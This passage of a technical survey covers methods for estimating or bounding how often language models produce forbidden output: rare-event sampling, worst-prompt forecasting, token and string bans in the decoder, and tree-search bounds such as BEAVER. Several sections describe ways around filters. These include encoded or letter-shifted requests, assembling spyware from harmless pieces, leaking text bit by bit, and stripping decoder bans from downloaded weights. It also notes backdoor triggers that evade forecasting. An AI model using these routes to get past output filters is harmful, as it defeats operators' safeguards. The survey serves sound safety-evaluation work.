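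One group of methods used importance sampling, drawing prompts from a distribution that favored tokens likely to raise the target token's logit and then reweighting the results. This works only if some of the sampled prompts produce the target token, because otherwise the estimate is zero.

The other group, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability without having to find such a prompt. It runs the model on random prompts and records the vector computed just before the output layer. It fits a distribution to these vectors and calculates how much of it lies in the region where the target token would have the highest logit. The better of two versions splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 vectors, this gives 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to reach probabilities near 10⁻⁹. This version assumes that the two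 parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still tend to take extreme values together. The simpler version, which fits a bell curve to the margin, did barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. They measured the error of an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This error is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite errors, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor doesn't know the true probabilities, so they could not make this adjustment.

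Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same kind of test without that adjustment, using an error measure that stays finite at zero. They also added their own method, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors, keeps the 40 percent that come closest to producing the target token, and replaces the rest with copies of these. It then moves the vectors at random, without letting any fall below the cutoff. The process repeats until the vectors produce the target token, and the estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

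These are the average errors when overestimates and underestimates count about equally:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated selection of activation vectors | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Recombined activation vectors | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Importance sampling, each token chosen separately | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, one token changed at a time | 456 | 453 | 380 |

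Importance sampling came last because it often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, and so estimated their probability as zero. Those estimates were wrong, since the tokens did occur in the 4.3 billion reference runs.

The ranking of the top two methods depends on which errors matter more. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombining vectors did best for all three models, because it tends to overestimate. That may suit an auditor who would rather have a false alarm than miss a danger. The reference values are also uncertain. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ should occur about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency can easily be off by half. When Parulekar and Liu left out targets that had occurred fewer than 20 times, their method no longer consistently beat recombination, even when both kinds of error counted about equally.

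Their method assumes that the vectors follow a particular heavy-tailed curve, in which extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. They tested this assumption on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal prompts and the two-layer model. One of the 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low, compared with 11 when they used a bell curve. An auditor would have trouble knowing which curve to use, because the two differ most where there are hardly any samples. The method may also count vectors that no text can produce, as boxes around word vectors do. Parulekar and Liu state that it is not a certification method.

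Wu and Hilton have a good reason to pursue extrapolation even though importance sampling did better in their own experiments. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a random-looking 256-bit code. No feasible search could find a prompt that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random gives the sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. But that estimate would be far too low if a developer had added a backdoor that prints the chosen hash for many secret prompts.

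All of these experiments used small transformers, prompts of independently drawn tokens, and single-token outputs. The words in ordinary prompts depend on one another, and most harmful responses are many tokens long.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts so far

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a set of test prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that a sampled response shows the unwanted behavior, then convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, the upper tails of many distributions have one of three general shapes. They assume a shape for which the highest scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts.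 They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the larger set.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the probability will be about 0.2 percent for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5 percent for the worst in a million. A developer could therefore expect harmful responses as the number of prompts grows, even if no test prompt had yet produced one.

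To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed on four Claude models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the probability of any harmful response. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, the method correctly predicted whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time in three out of four cases.

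These forecasts have no guaranteed margin of error. They assume that the straight line continues beyond the data, and with only ten points, a different set of test prompts can change the slope considerably. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, while the services they have in mind answer billions of prompts.

Jones and colleagues point out that searching directly for bad prompts has different weaknesses. It can find failures too rare for ordinary users ever to encounter, and it can miss others if it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck at a local maximum. Forecasting avoids these problems only by assuming that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. An attacker who adapts to the model's responses breaks this assumption. So does a backdoor with a single secret trigger, because the ten highest scores among the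 other prompts carry no information about it.

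## Ruling out exact strings for every prompt

Some claims that cover every prompt have short proofs because they don't depend on most of the network. The last layer and the decoder turn one vector into one token, and both are simple enough to analyze completely, whatever the earlier layers compute.

### Tokens that can never have the highest logit

The last layer of a transformer receives a vector x that depends on all the text so far. It has an output vector wᵥ for each token v, and computes the token's logit as

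zᵥ = wᵥ · x + bᵥ

The dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The constant bᵥ is called the bias, and many models leave it out. Suppose a model has no biases, vectors of two numbers, and four tokens with these output vectors:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 1), C = (−1, −1), D = (−0.2, 0)

A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and D lies inside it. D is a weighted average of the corners, 0.4A + 0.3B + 0.3C, so its logit is the same average of their logits:

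z_D = 0.4 z_A + 0.3 z_B + 0.3 z_C

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so D never has the highest logit. It ties for the highest only when x = (0, 0), where all four logits are zero.

The argument works in any number of dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, which here is the triangle. Demeter and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a token's output vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, and there are no biases, the token never has the highest logit. Greedy decoding therefore never writes that token after any prompt, apart from ties and rounding errors. Sampling still can, because softmax gives every token some probability. At x = (1, 0), D has the second-highest logit and a probability of 19 percent.

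Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, extended the test to models with biases. A token t can win if some vector x satisfies

(wⱼ − wₜ) · x + (bⱼ − bₜ) < 0 for every other token j

These are linear inequalities in x, so linear programming either finds such a vector or proves that there is none. Biases can change the answer. If D had a bias of 0.5 and the others had none, D would win at x = (0, 0). If A had a bias of −1,000, it could win only when the first coordinate of x was above 500, a value a real network might never produce. Grivas and colleagues therefore limited every coordinate to between −100 and 100.

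Linear programming was too slow to run for every token in a large vocabulary, so Grivas and colleagues first ran a quick search for a vector x that gives token t the highest logit. The search starts at x = wₜ. At each step, it finds the token with the highest logit and reflects x across the boundary where that token's logit equals t's. If t still didn't have the highest logit after 2,500 steps, they used linear programming to determine whether any such vector exists. Most tokens in the language models took one or two steps.

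Grivas and colleagues tested 150 models and found tokens that could never rank first in 13 of them. All 13 were translation models from one collection, with biases and vectors of 512 numbers. The seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had no such tokens. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every point lies farther out than the others in some direction. Even with 10,000 random output vectors, the researchers expected every token to be able to rank first once the vectors had more than about 30 coordinates.

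Most of the tokens they found were single characters or garbled symbols. One of the few exceptions was a capitalized fragment of the Russian word for "preliminary". The model could still write that word with other tokens, so the proof ruled out one token sequence but not the text.

Later work has not contradicted this. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two more language models and found no such tokens. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how a customer could look for them through a company's service without access to the weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) still treats it as reasonable to assume that a language model can predict every token.

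A developer could create such a token deliberately. Many transformers normalize x just before the last layer, which limits its length and therefore the size of every logit. If the developer gives a token a bias so negative that its highest possible logit is below the lowest possible logit of some other token, greedy decoding can never choose the biased token. The proof is one line of arithmetic. But this method bans the token everywhere, and most forbidden strings are made of tokens the model also needs for ordinary text.

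### Vectors that no prompt produces

Even if the linear-programming test finds a vector for which a token wins, the model may be unable to write the token, since it can do so only if some prompt produces such a vector. In the example, A wins only if the first coordinate of x is positive. If every prompt produced a vector with a negative first coordinate, greedy decoding would never write A, although A is a corner of the triangle. Proving that no prompt produces a vector for which a token wins would require bounds on all the earlier layers for every prompt, which current methods cannot provide.

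*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that language models are almost always injective, meaning that different prompts produce different final vectors. For any two different prompts, the proof treats the distance between the final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it.

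The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover models that use ReLU. It also has exceptions, such as a model that gives two tokens identical input vectors. Rounding could make two vectors equal, but Nikolaou and colleagues compared billions of pairs in six models and found no matches.

Injectivity means that a prompt can be recovered from the vectors it produces inside a model. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used the last-layer vectors at every position in the smallest GPT-2 to recover 97.5 percent of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. However, this method starts from vectors that a prompt has already produced. If we choose a vector ourselves, there may be no prompt that produces it. For example, suppose we number all the prompts, and prompt n produces the vector (−1, 1/n). Every prompt has its own vector,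 so the function is injective, but greedy decoding writes B for every prompt.

Jiang and Haghtalab prove the opposite property, that every output vector has some input. They consider a network block that computes f(N(x)) + x, where N is normalization and f is any continuous function. Because N(x) has limited length, f(N(x)) does too. To reach a target y, we need an x that equals y − f(N(x)). The right-hand side stays within a fixed distance of zero, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. That point is the x we need, but it usually isn't the vector of any token. The other theorem does apply to real prompts, but neither theorem shows which outputs those prompts can reach.

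Short prompts can make a model produce many different tokens. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. With three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, they succeeded at least 85 percent of the time when the chosen token was among the 75 most likely to begin with. Adding four tokens or fewer made even some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A token's very low probability after ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that no prompt will make greedy decoding produce it.

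Counting alone proves that short prompts cannot produce most long strings. Greedy decoding gives each prompt one response, so a model cannot have more responses than prompts. With Gemma 4's vocabulary, there are about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸ prompts of up to 20 tokens and 5 × 10²¹⁶ strings of 40 tokens, so these prompts can produce fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁸ of those strings.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved a stronger result that also covers arbitrary input vectors. If a model cannot distinguish vectors that are closer than ε, and each of the m input vectors has d coordinates and length at most r, the number of different responses is at most

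(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

The longest strings a model can reliably be made to write should therefore grow in proportion to m, and they did in tests on several families of models. After refinements, the theoretical limit on the growth rate was about 5 to 11 times the measured rate. With a further assumption about precision, Meyer and colleagues showed that the number of responses is finite even if the prompt can have any length. They note that if greedy decoding never writes a string, no prompt can make the probability of sampling it higher than 50 percent.

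The count doesn't identify any particular string as unreachable, and it is least useful for the strings people care about. Ordinary text stayed reachable at greater lengths than random tokens did, and a user who knows a short string can ask the model to repeat it. If the model complies, the claim that it never writes the string is false, even if the user learned nothing new. A developer who wants to protect a password might therefore exclude prompts that already contain it, but would still have to prove the claim for every other prompt.

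### Blocking a string in the decoder

The decoder is an ordinary program that the operator can change. To ban a set of tokens, it sets their logits to minus infinity before applying softmax. According to *(G)I-DLE* (2025), the new probability of a token v is

Q(v) = 0 if v is banned, and P(v) / (total probability of the tokens that are not banned) otherwise

In the customer-service example, the program denied a request with probability 0.019. If the operator bans that action, the other three probabilities rise from 0.637 to 0.649, from 0.202 to 0.206, and from 0.142 to 0.145, and the program never denies a request, whatever the prompt. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) notes that many commercial services let users ban tokens or adjust their logits. Subtracting a finite amount from a token's logit makes the token less likely, but its probability stays above zero.

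Two common decoding rules also give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k tokens with the highest logits. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it would remove the denial in this example, because the other three actions already add up to 0.981. But after another prompt, a denial might be the most likely action, and top-p would keep it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that the set of tokens top-p keeps depends on the preceding text. To prove that truncation always removes a token, we would need bounds on the logits for every prompt. Top-k with k = 2 can also produce D from the earlier example, which greedy decoding never writes. At x = (1, 0), top-k keeps A and D and picks D 23 percent of the time.

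To ban a string without banning all its tokens, the decoder has to keep track of what it has written. A finite automaton does this with a fixed list of states and a rule for changing state after each character. For the string "bad", three states are enough:

- State 0: the text ends in neither "b" nor "ba".
- State 1: the text ends in "b".
- State 2: the text ends in "ba".

The decoder checks each possible token by running its characters through the automaton. It blocks the token if "bad" would appear at any point. For a vocabulary of seven tokens, the table below gives the state after each one:

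| Current state | b | a | d | ba | ad | bad | dab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | blocked | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | blocked | blocked | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | blocked | 2 | 0 | blocked | blocked |

The token "dab" is allowed at the start of a response but not after "ba", because the text would then read "badab". The token "d" is blocked only after "ba". The decoder always allows the end marker, so it never runs out of options.

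A short induction proves that "bad" never appears. The response starts empty, so it doesn't contain the string. Suppose it doesn't contain the string after some number of tokens. If the next token completed "bad", that token would contain the final "d". The automaton tracks whether the earlier text ends in "b" or "ba", so it would detect the completed string, and the decoder would give the token a probability of zero. The response therefore doesn't contain "bad" after the next token either, and the same argument applies to every later token.

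The proof doesn't depend on the prompt, the weights or the temperature, so the guarantee covers every prompt and every language model with this vocabulary, under both greedy decoding and sampling. It also covers every way of splitting the string into tokens, because the automaton reads characters. It doesn't cover text the user supplies. If the prompt ends in "ba" and the model continues with "d", a screen that shows both together will display "bad". To prevent this, the operator can run the prompt through the automaton first.

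Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, build such tables automatically. They write the conversion from tokens to characters as a second automaton and combine it with the one that describes the permitted text. They mainly use this to enforce formats rather than ban words. Constraints raised the share of a small Gemma model's answers that followed the required format from 9 percent to 100 percent. Building the table took at most a few milliseconds, and using it added a few microseconds per token. A ban permits nearly every token in nearly every state, which makes the table large. With Gemma 4's vocabulary, the three states for "bad" would need about 786,000 entries. To save time, Koo and colleagues compute lists of permitted tokens in advance for common cases.

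### What a ban costs

The automaton for "bad" also blocks "badge" and "badminton". The operator can add states that check whether the word continues, but must also decide whether to block "Bad", "b a d" and spellings that use lookalike letters from other alphabets. The proof covers only the variants on the operator's list.

Blocking one token at a time can also distort the rest of the text. Suppose "bad" is banned, and a model starts with "good" half the time and "ba" the other half. After "ba", it writes "d" 98 percent of the time and "th" 2 percent. If the decoder blocks "d" after "ba", half of all responses will be "bath". If it instead discards every response that contains "bad" and tries again, only about 2 percent will be "bath", because it throws out most responses that start with "ba". Retrying keeps the permitted responses in their original proportions, but it takes about two attempts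 per response here, and far more if the model nearly always writes the banned string.

Ideally, the model would account for the ban from the first token. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this is easy for older models that look only at the last few words, because one can combine them directly with an automaton. Nobody has a comparable method for neural networks. Fine-tuning the network on text without the banned word is inefficient, because the examples never include what it should avoid.

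*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with enforced bans in the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the most obvious related words. The researchers used 194 Italian cards and counted a description as valid if it contained neither the target word nor any form of the forbidden words. When they only told Google's Gemma 3 4B which words to avoid, 91.2 percent of its descriptions were valid. When the decoder blocked every token that overlapped with a forbidden word, 98.5 percent were valid. When the decoder instead went back and blocked a forbidden word's first token only after the model had generated the complete word, 96.4 percent were valid.

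Almost all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the target word. The rules of the game forbade this, but the target was not on the list of blocked words, so the bans worked as designed without preventing it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in its reasoning mode, did worse with either kind of blocking than with instructions alone, partly because it gave away the target more often.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can get around a ban in the decoder by using a different decoder, just as they can get around an output filter. They can also remove a ban built into the last layer's biases by changing those biases.

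### From strings to meanings

Users can get around a ban on exact strings by asking the model for a paraphrase, or by asking it to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, which turns "bad" into "cbe". A filter that forbids meanings would have to recognize every such version.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can always judge correctly whether an output is harmful. They start with requests for computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a program runs some other program and then deletes the user's files. It deletes the files only if the other program finishes, so a perfect filter would have to decide whether any given program finishes, which no algorithm can do. They acknowledge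 that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they point to the long struggle against computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

Their next argument also applies to responses of limited length. Suppose that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded, as long as the user can decode it, and that the model can carry out any encoding the user describes. For any forbidden text and any acceptable one, there is a code that turns the first into the second. A filter that sees only the response cannot detect whether the user has the key. If it has to rule out every possible code, it must block everything or nothing.

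This argument proves less than it seems to, because a code that turns a long recipe into the word "hello" is useful only if the key contains the recipe, which means the user already had it. Practical attacks need a simple code, such as shifting letters or standard encryption, that works on text the user doesn't know. A filter could try to block anything that looks encoded, but some codes produce text that looks ordinary.

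A user can also get around a limit on what one response may contain by assembling harmful content from several harmless responses. For example, someone could ask in separate conversations for an email with an attachment, a function that records keystrokes and a function that sends a file, then combine them into spyware. Even a system that can only answer "yes" or "no" could reveal a text one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 8,000 questions. The model would have to use the same text every time, which is unlikely if it samples a new one for each conversation but easy if the text is a stored document.

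An operator could filter prompts instead of responses, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter with much less computing power than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof hides harmful requests in time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computation to open. The model can do enough computation to open them, but the filter can't. The models in the proof are artificial. An operator could also avoid the problem by giving the filter as much computing power as the model, though this would cost more.

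### Proving claims relative to an oracle

The undecidability argument concerns filters that must be right about every program, so it doesn't rule out a filter that makes mistakes in only one direction. For example, a filter could accept only programs in a small language that has no commands for deleting files. It would reject many harmless programs, but no program it accepted could delete the user's files. This is the same compromise as in sound but incomplete verification.

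More generally, an operator can filter responses with any oracle that always finishes. The system runs the oracle on each complete response and, if the oracle labels it forbidden, sends a fixed refusal that the operator has already checked. Qₓ(B) is therefore 0 for every prompt x, whatever the language model generates.

This guarantee still covers only the oracle's labels. If the oracle is a neural network, its mistakes are hard to rule out, as the attempts to verify guardrail classifiers showed.

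Glukhov and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative, in which the system may send only responses from a list that people have approved in advance. Reviewers can judge the meaning of each response directly. The list also limits how much a user can learn, since a choice among 1,000 responses carries at most 10 bits, not counting information from the timing. But the system can no longer write anything new, which is the main reason to use a language model.

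An oracle that checks complete responses also makes users wait, because the system can't show any text until the check is finished. If the oracle has to run a program or a second large model, checking every response may cost too much.

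## Bounding the probability of a bad response to one prompt

When a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone who has them can remove its filter, so we need to know Pₓ(B), the probability that the model itself gives a forbidden response to a prompt x. For a single prompt, we can put guaranteed limits on this probability by running the model on many partial responses and recording the exact probability of each. This doesn't require analyzing the network's layers.

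### The tree of responses

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. One call to the model, meaning one run on a partial response, gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path from the root gives the probability that a response begins with the tokens on that path.

Suppose a model has only the tokens a and b and the end marker, and the oracle forbids any response that contains b. The first call, on the empty response, gives a probability of 0.6 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.1 to the end marker. A second call, on the partial response "a", gives 0.2 to a, 0.1 to b and 0.7 to the end marker. The tree now has five leaves:

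| Response so far | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.3 | forbidden |
| end | 0.1 | acceptable |
| a, b | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | forbidden |
| a, end | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | acceptable |
| a, a | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | unresolved |

The forbidden leaves add up to 0.36, so Pₓ(B) is at least 0.36. At worst, every response that starts with "aa" goes on to include b, so Pₓ(B) is at most 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. In general, if μ(s) is the probability that a response begins with s, F is the set of leaves confirmed as forbidden, and U is the set of unresolved leaves, then

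Σ_F μ(s) ≤ Pₓ(B) ≤ Σ_F μ(s) + Σ_U μ(s)

Each further call can only narrow the range. If a third call, on "aa", gave the same probabilities as the second, the range would shrink to between 0.372 and 0.396. These bounds don't depend on random sampling, unlike the importance-sampling estimates of Angell and colleagues.

The upper bound depends on counting the unresolved leaves. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) built a similar tree, 2 to 10 tokens deep, in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, and put the leftover probability into an end state that counts as neither good nor bad. In one test they followed Mistral-7B for five tokens. At each step they kept the most likely tokens, stopping at 80 percent of the probability or 15 tokens, whichever came first. The tree had about 260,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The calculated probability of text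 that leaned toward male terms was 3.65 percent. But if each step keeps only 80 percent of the probability, five steps can leave out 67 percent of it. For the full model, 3.65 percent is only a lower bound, and a result of zero would not show that such text never occurs.

### Expanding the most probable branch first

BEAVER, the method of Wadhwa and colleagues, computes both bounds. In the version they revised in November 2026, it repeats these steps:

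1. Pick the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
2. If the leaf is a finished response, ask the oracle for a verdict and update the bounds.
3. If it is unfinished, call the model once and add a new leaf for each possible next token.
4. Stop when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of calls runs out.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, step 3 would add too many leaves. BEAVER therefore keeps at most 500 tokens at each step, and no more than it needs to cover 99 percent of the probability. It counts the probability of the dropped tokens as unresolved, so the bounds remain correct.

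For some oracles, BEAVER can also stop early. Once a response contains b, no continuation can remove it, so the first example needed no calls beyond that point. Wadhwa and colleagues give the example of a toy model that writes computer commands and an oracle that forbids deleting files or changing permissions. BEAVER makes eight calls and proves that at least 9 percent of responses are forbidden if it waits for finished responses, but it makes only five calls and proves at least 17 percent if it checks partial ones. Other oracles only work on complete responses, because a half-written program that fails to compile may compile once it is finished.

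The rule in step 1 reaches a given tolerance in the fewest calls possible for any method that starts from an empty tree and expands one partial response per call. A partial response is never more probable than its own beginning, so if one with probability above the tolerance hasn't been expanded, either it or one of its beginnings is still an unresolved leaf above the tolerance. Every method therefore has to expand all partial responses above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. The theorem leaves out early stopping, which can only reduce the number of calls.

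BEAVER doesn't always get the narrowest range for a given number of calls. Suppose two leaves remain. One has a probability of 0.5 and splits into five equally likely continuations, and the other has a probability of 0.4 and always ends at the next token. BEAVER expands the first, which resolves nothing, while expanding the second would have let the oracle settle 0.4 at once. Wadhwa and colleagues tried two other rules, one that picks leaves at random in proportion to their probability and one that favors branches where violations have already been found. On one set of prompts, these proved 65 and 73 safe, respectively, compared with BEAVER's 54, but they used 30 to 40 percent more calls.

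### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each. Every prompt began with instructions designed to make the model misbehave.

In the privacy task, the prompt lists five people with their email addresses, taken from the published emails of the energy company Enron, and the model has to give a sixth person's address. The oracle forbids any response that contains one of 3,294 real addresses. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program that breaks off just before a line labeled insecure, and the oracle applies 64 fixed rules for spotting insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence. The oracle is Detoxify, a neural network that scores text for toxicity, and it forbids a response if any beginning of it scores at least 0.5. Responses can be up to 16 tokens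 long in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

BEAVER labels a prompt risky if it proves that more than 10 percent of responses are forbidden, and safe if it proves that at least 90 percent are acceptable. It leaves all other prompts open. These are the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts:

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
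| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt in the code and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds in the privacy task. It worked on 32 prompts at once, which let it finish all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes using one graphics processor, or two processors for the largest model. Detoxify took up 73 percent of the time in the toxicity task because BEAVER runs it after every token.

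The comparison method draws whole responses at random and adds the exact probability of each new response to the forbidden or the acceptable total. This is also sound, but a repeated response adds no information, and each new one requires a call for every token. Across the five models, BEAVER proved 592 prompts risky in the code task, compared with 485 for sampling. In the toxicity task, it proved 7.6 times as many as sampling did. BEAVER used fewer calls in both tasks, even though sampling could stop as soon as it had a verdict and BEAVER continued until it reached its tolerance. In the privacy task, the verdicts were almost the same, but sampling needed about 13 times as many calls.

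All of these verdicts depend on the oracle. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Verdicts can also change between runs with the same settings. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different probabilities.

### Why "safe" is far from "never"

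A prompt that BEAVER labels safe may still produce a forbidden response one time in ten. A much lower limit is hard to prove. To show that at most one response in a million is forbidden, BEAVER would have to confirm that 99.9999 percent are acceptable. It can show that more than 10 percent are forbidden just by finding enough of them, without exploring the rest of the tree. BEAVER also drops some tokens and branches to save memory, and the upper bound on Pₓ(B) can't fall below their share of the probability, no matter how long it runs. That share averaged 2.4 percent in the code task and 1.8 percent in the toxicity task.

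Keeping everything would not solve the problem, because much of the probability is spread over a huge number of unlikely responses. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each step, and every response is 32 tokens long. There are then 2³², or about 4.3 billion, equally likely responses. After ten tokens, every partial response has a probability of 1/1,024, which is below a tolerance of 0.001. BEAVER would therefore stop after 1,023 calls, before finishing any response. If the oracle only judges finished responses, the bounds would still be 0 and 1.

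The number of calls equals the number of partial responses above the tolerance. At any length, fewer than 1,000 partial responses can each have a probability above 0.001, since their probabilities add up to at most 1. With 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 calls, and it averaged about 1,140 in the code task and 540 in the toxicity task. This maximum grows only in proportion to the length limit. But longer responses are less likely, so more of them fall below the tolerance and stay unresolved. Lowering the tolerance can resolve more of them, but for Qwen3-4B in the code task, making it 100 times smaller took 28 times as many calls and shrank the average gap between the bounds only from 39 to 15 percentage points. In the toxicity task, it took about 50 times as many calls, and the gap shrank from 27 to 18 points.

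The gap is smaller when the operator restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. Only 9 of Qwen3-4B's 300 code prompts remained unresolved with a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, compared with 144 at temperature 1 with no restrictions. None remained unresolved under greedy decoding, because there is only one response to check. These proofs cover only the decoding settings that BEAVER verified.

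BEAVER also counts a response as finished when it reaches the length limit, so a model that writes 32 harmless tokens and then something forbidden would pass. Since 32 tokens is about two lines of code, the results provide little evidence about the paragraphs and programs that people usually request.

### Following the harmful branches first

If forbidden responses are very rare, a search that follows the most probable branches will spend nearly all its time on acceptable ones. Nazeri and colleagues, in their work from July 2026, instead look for branches that seem to lead toward harm. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model, then record the vectors that the model under test computes for each response. The difference between the two averages is a direction v, which roughly represents harmfulness. The search then expands the partial response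 s with the highest score

f(s) = (b/n + Σₗ cos(v, rₗ(s))) · μ(s)

Here rₗ(s) is the model's vector for s after layer l, and the cosine measures how closely that vector points in the direction v. n is the number of tokens in s, and the constant b gives short partial responses a chance of being chosen. Without the part in parentheses, this would be BEAVER's rule.

The search adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The total is a sound lower bound on Pₓ(B) even if the direction v has nothing to do with harm, because a poorly chosen direction only makes the search miss harmful responses. Angell and colleagues use a similar internal direction to alter their copy of the model.

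Nazeri and colleagues tested three models on a handful of prompts, with responses of up to 128 tokens, and compared their method with ordinary sampling. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total, which is enough for only about 12 to 70 sampled responses. The table gives some of their results at temperature 1 with top-k of 10, including the Clopper-Pearson intervals from the sampled responses:

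| Model and request | Harmful share in samples | 95% interval from samples | Lower bound from guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive ingredients | 0 | 0 to 26% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, explosive ingredients | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, methods of bank robbery | 8.6% | 2.4 to 21% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 4.7% | 0.6 to 16% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

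In the first two rows, sampling found no harmful responses, but the guided search found some. Although softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, top-k sampling could have made every harmful response impossible, so the search was not guaranteed to find any. In one experiment, it found that an odd token, "IAA", led the model to give harmful answers. The token had a low probability but was always among the ten most likely.

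The last two rows show how loose the bounds can be. For the bank-robbery request, the guided bound is about six million times lower than the bottom of the interval from sampling. The search found a few very unlikely harmful responses but missed the common ones, which turned up in a few dozen random samples. A developer who saw only the guided bound might conclude that harmful responses were extremely rare.

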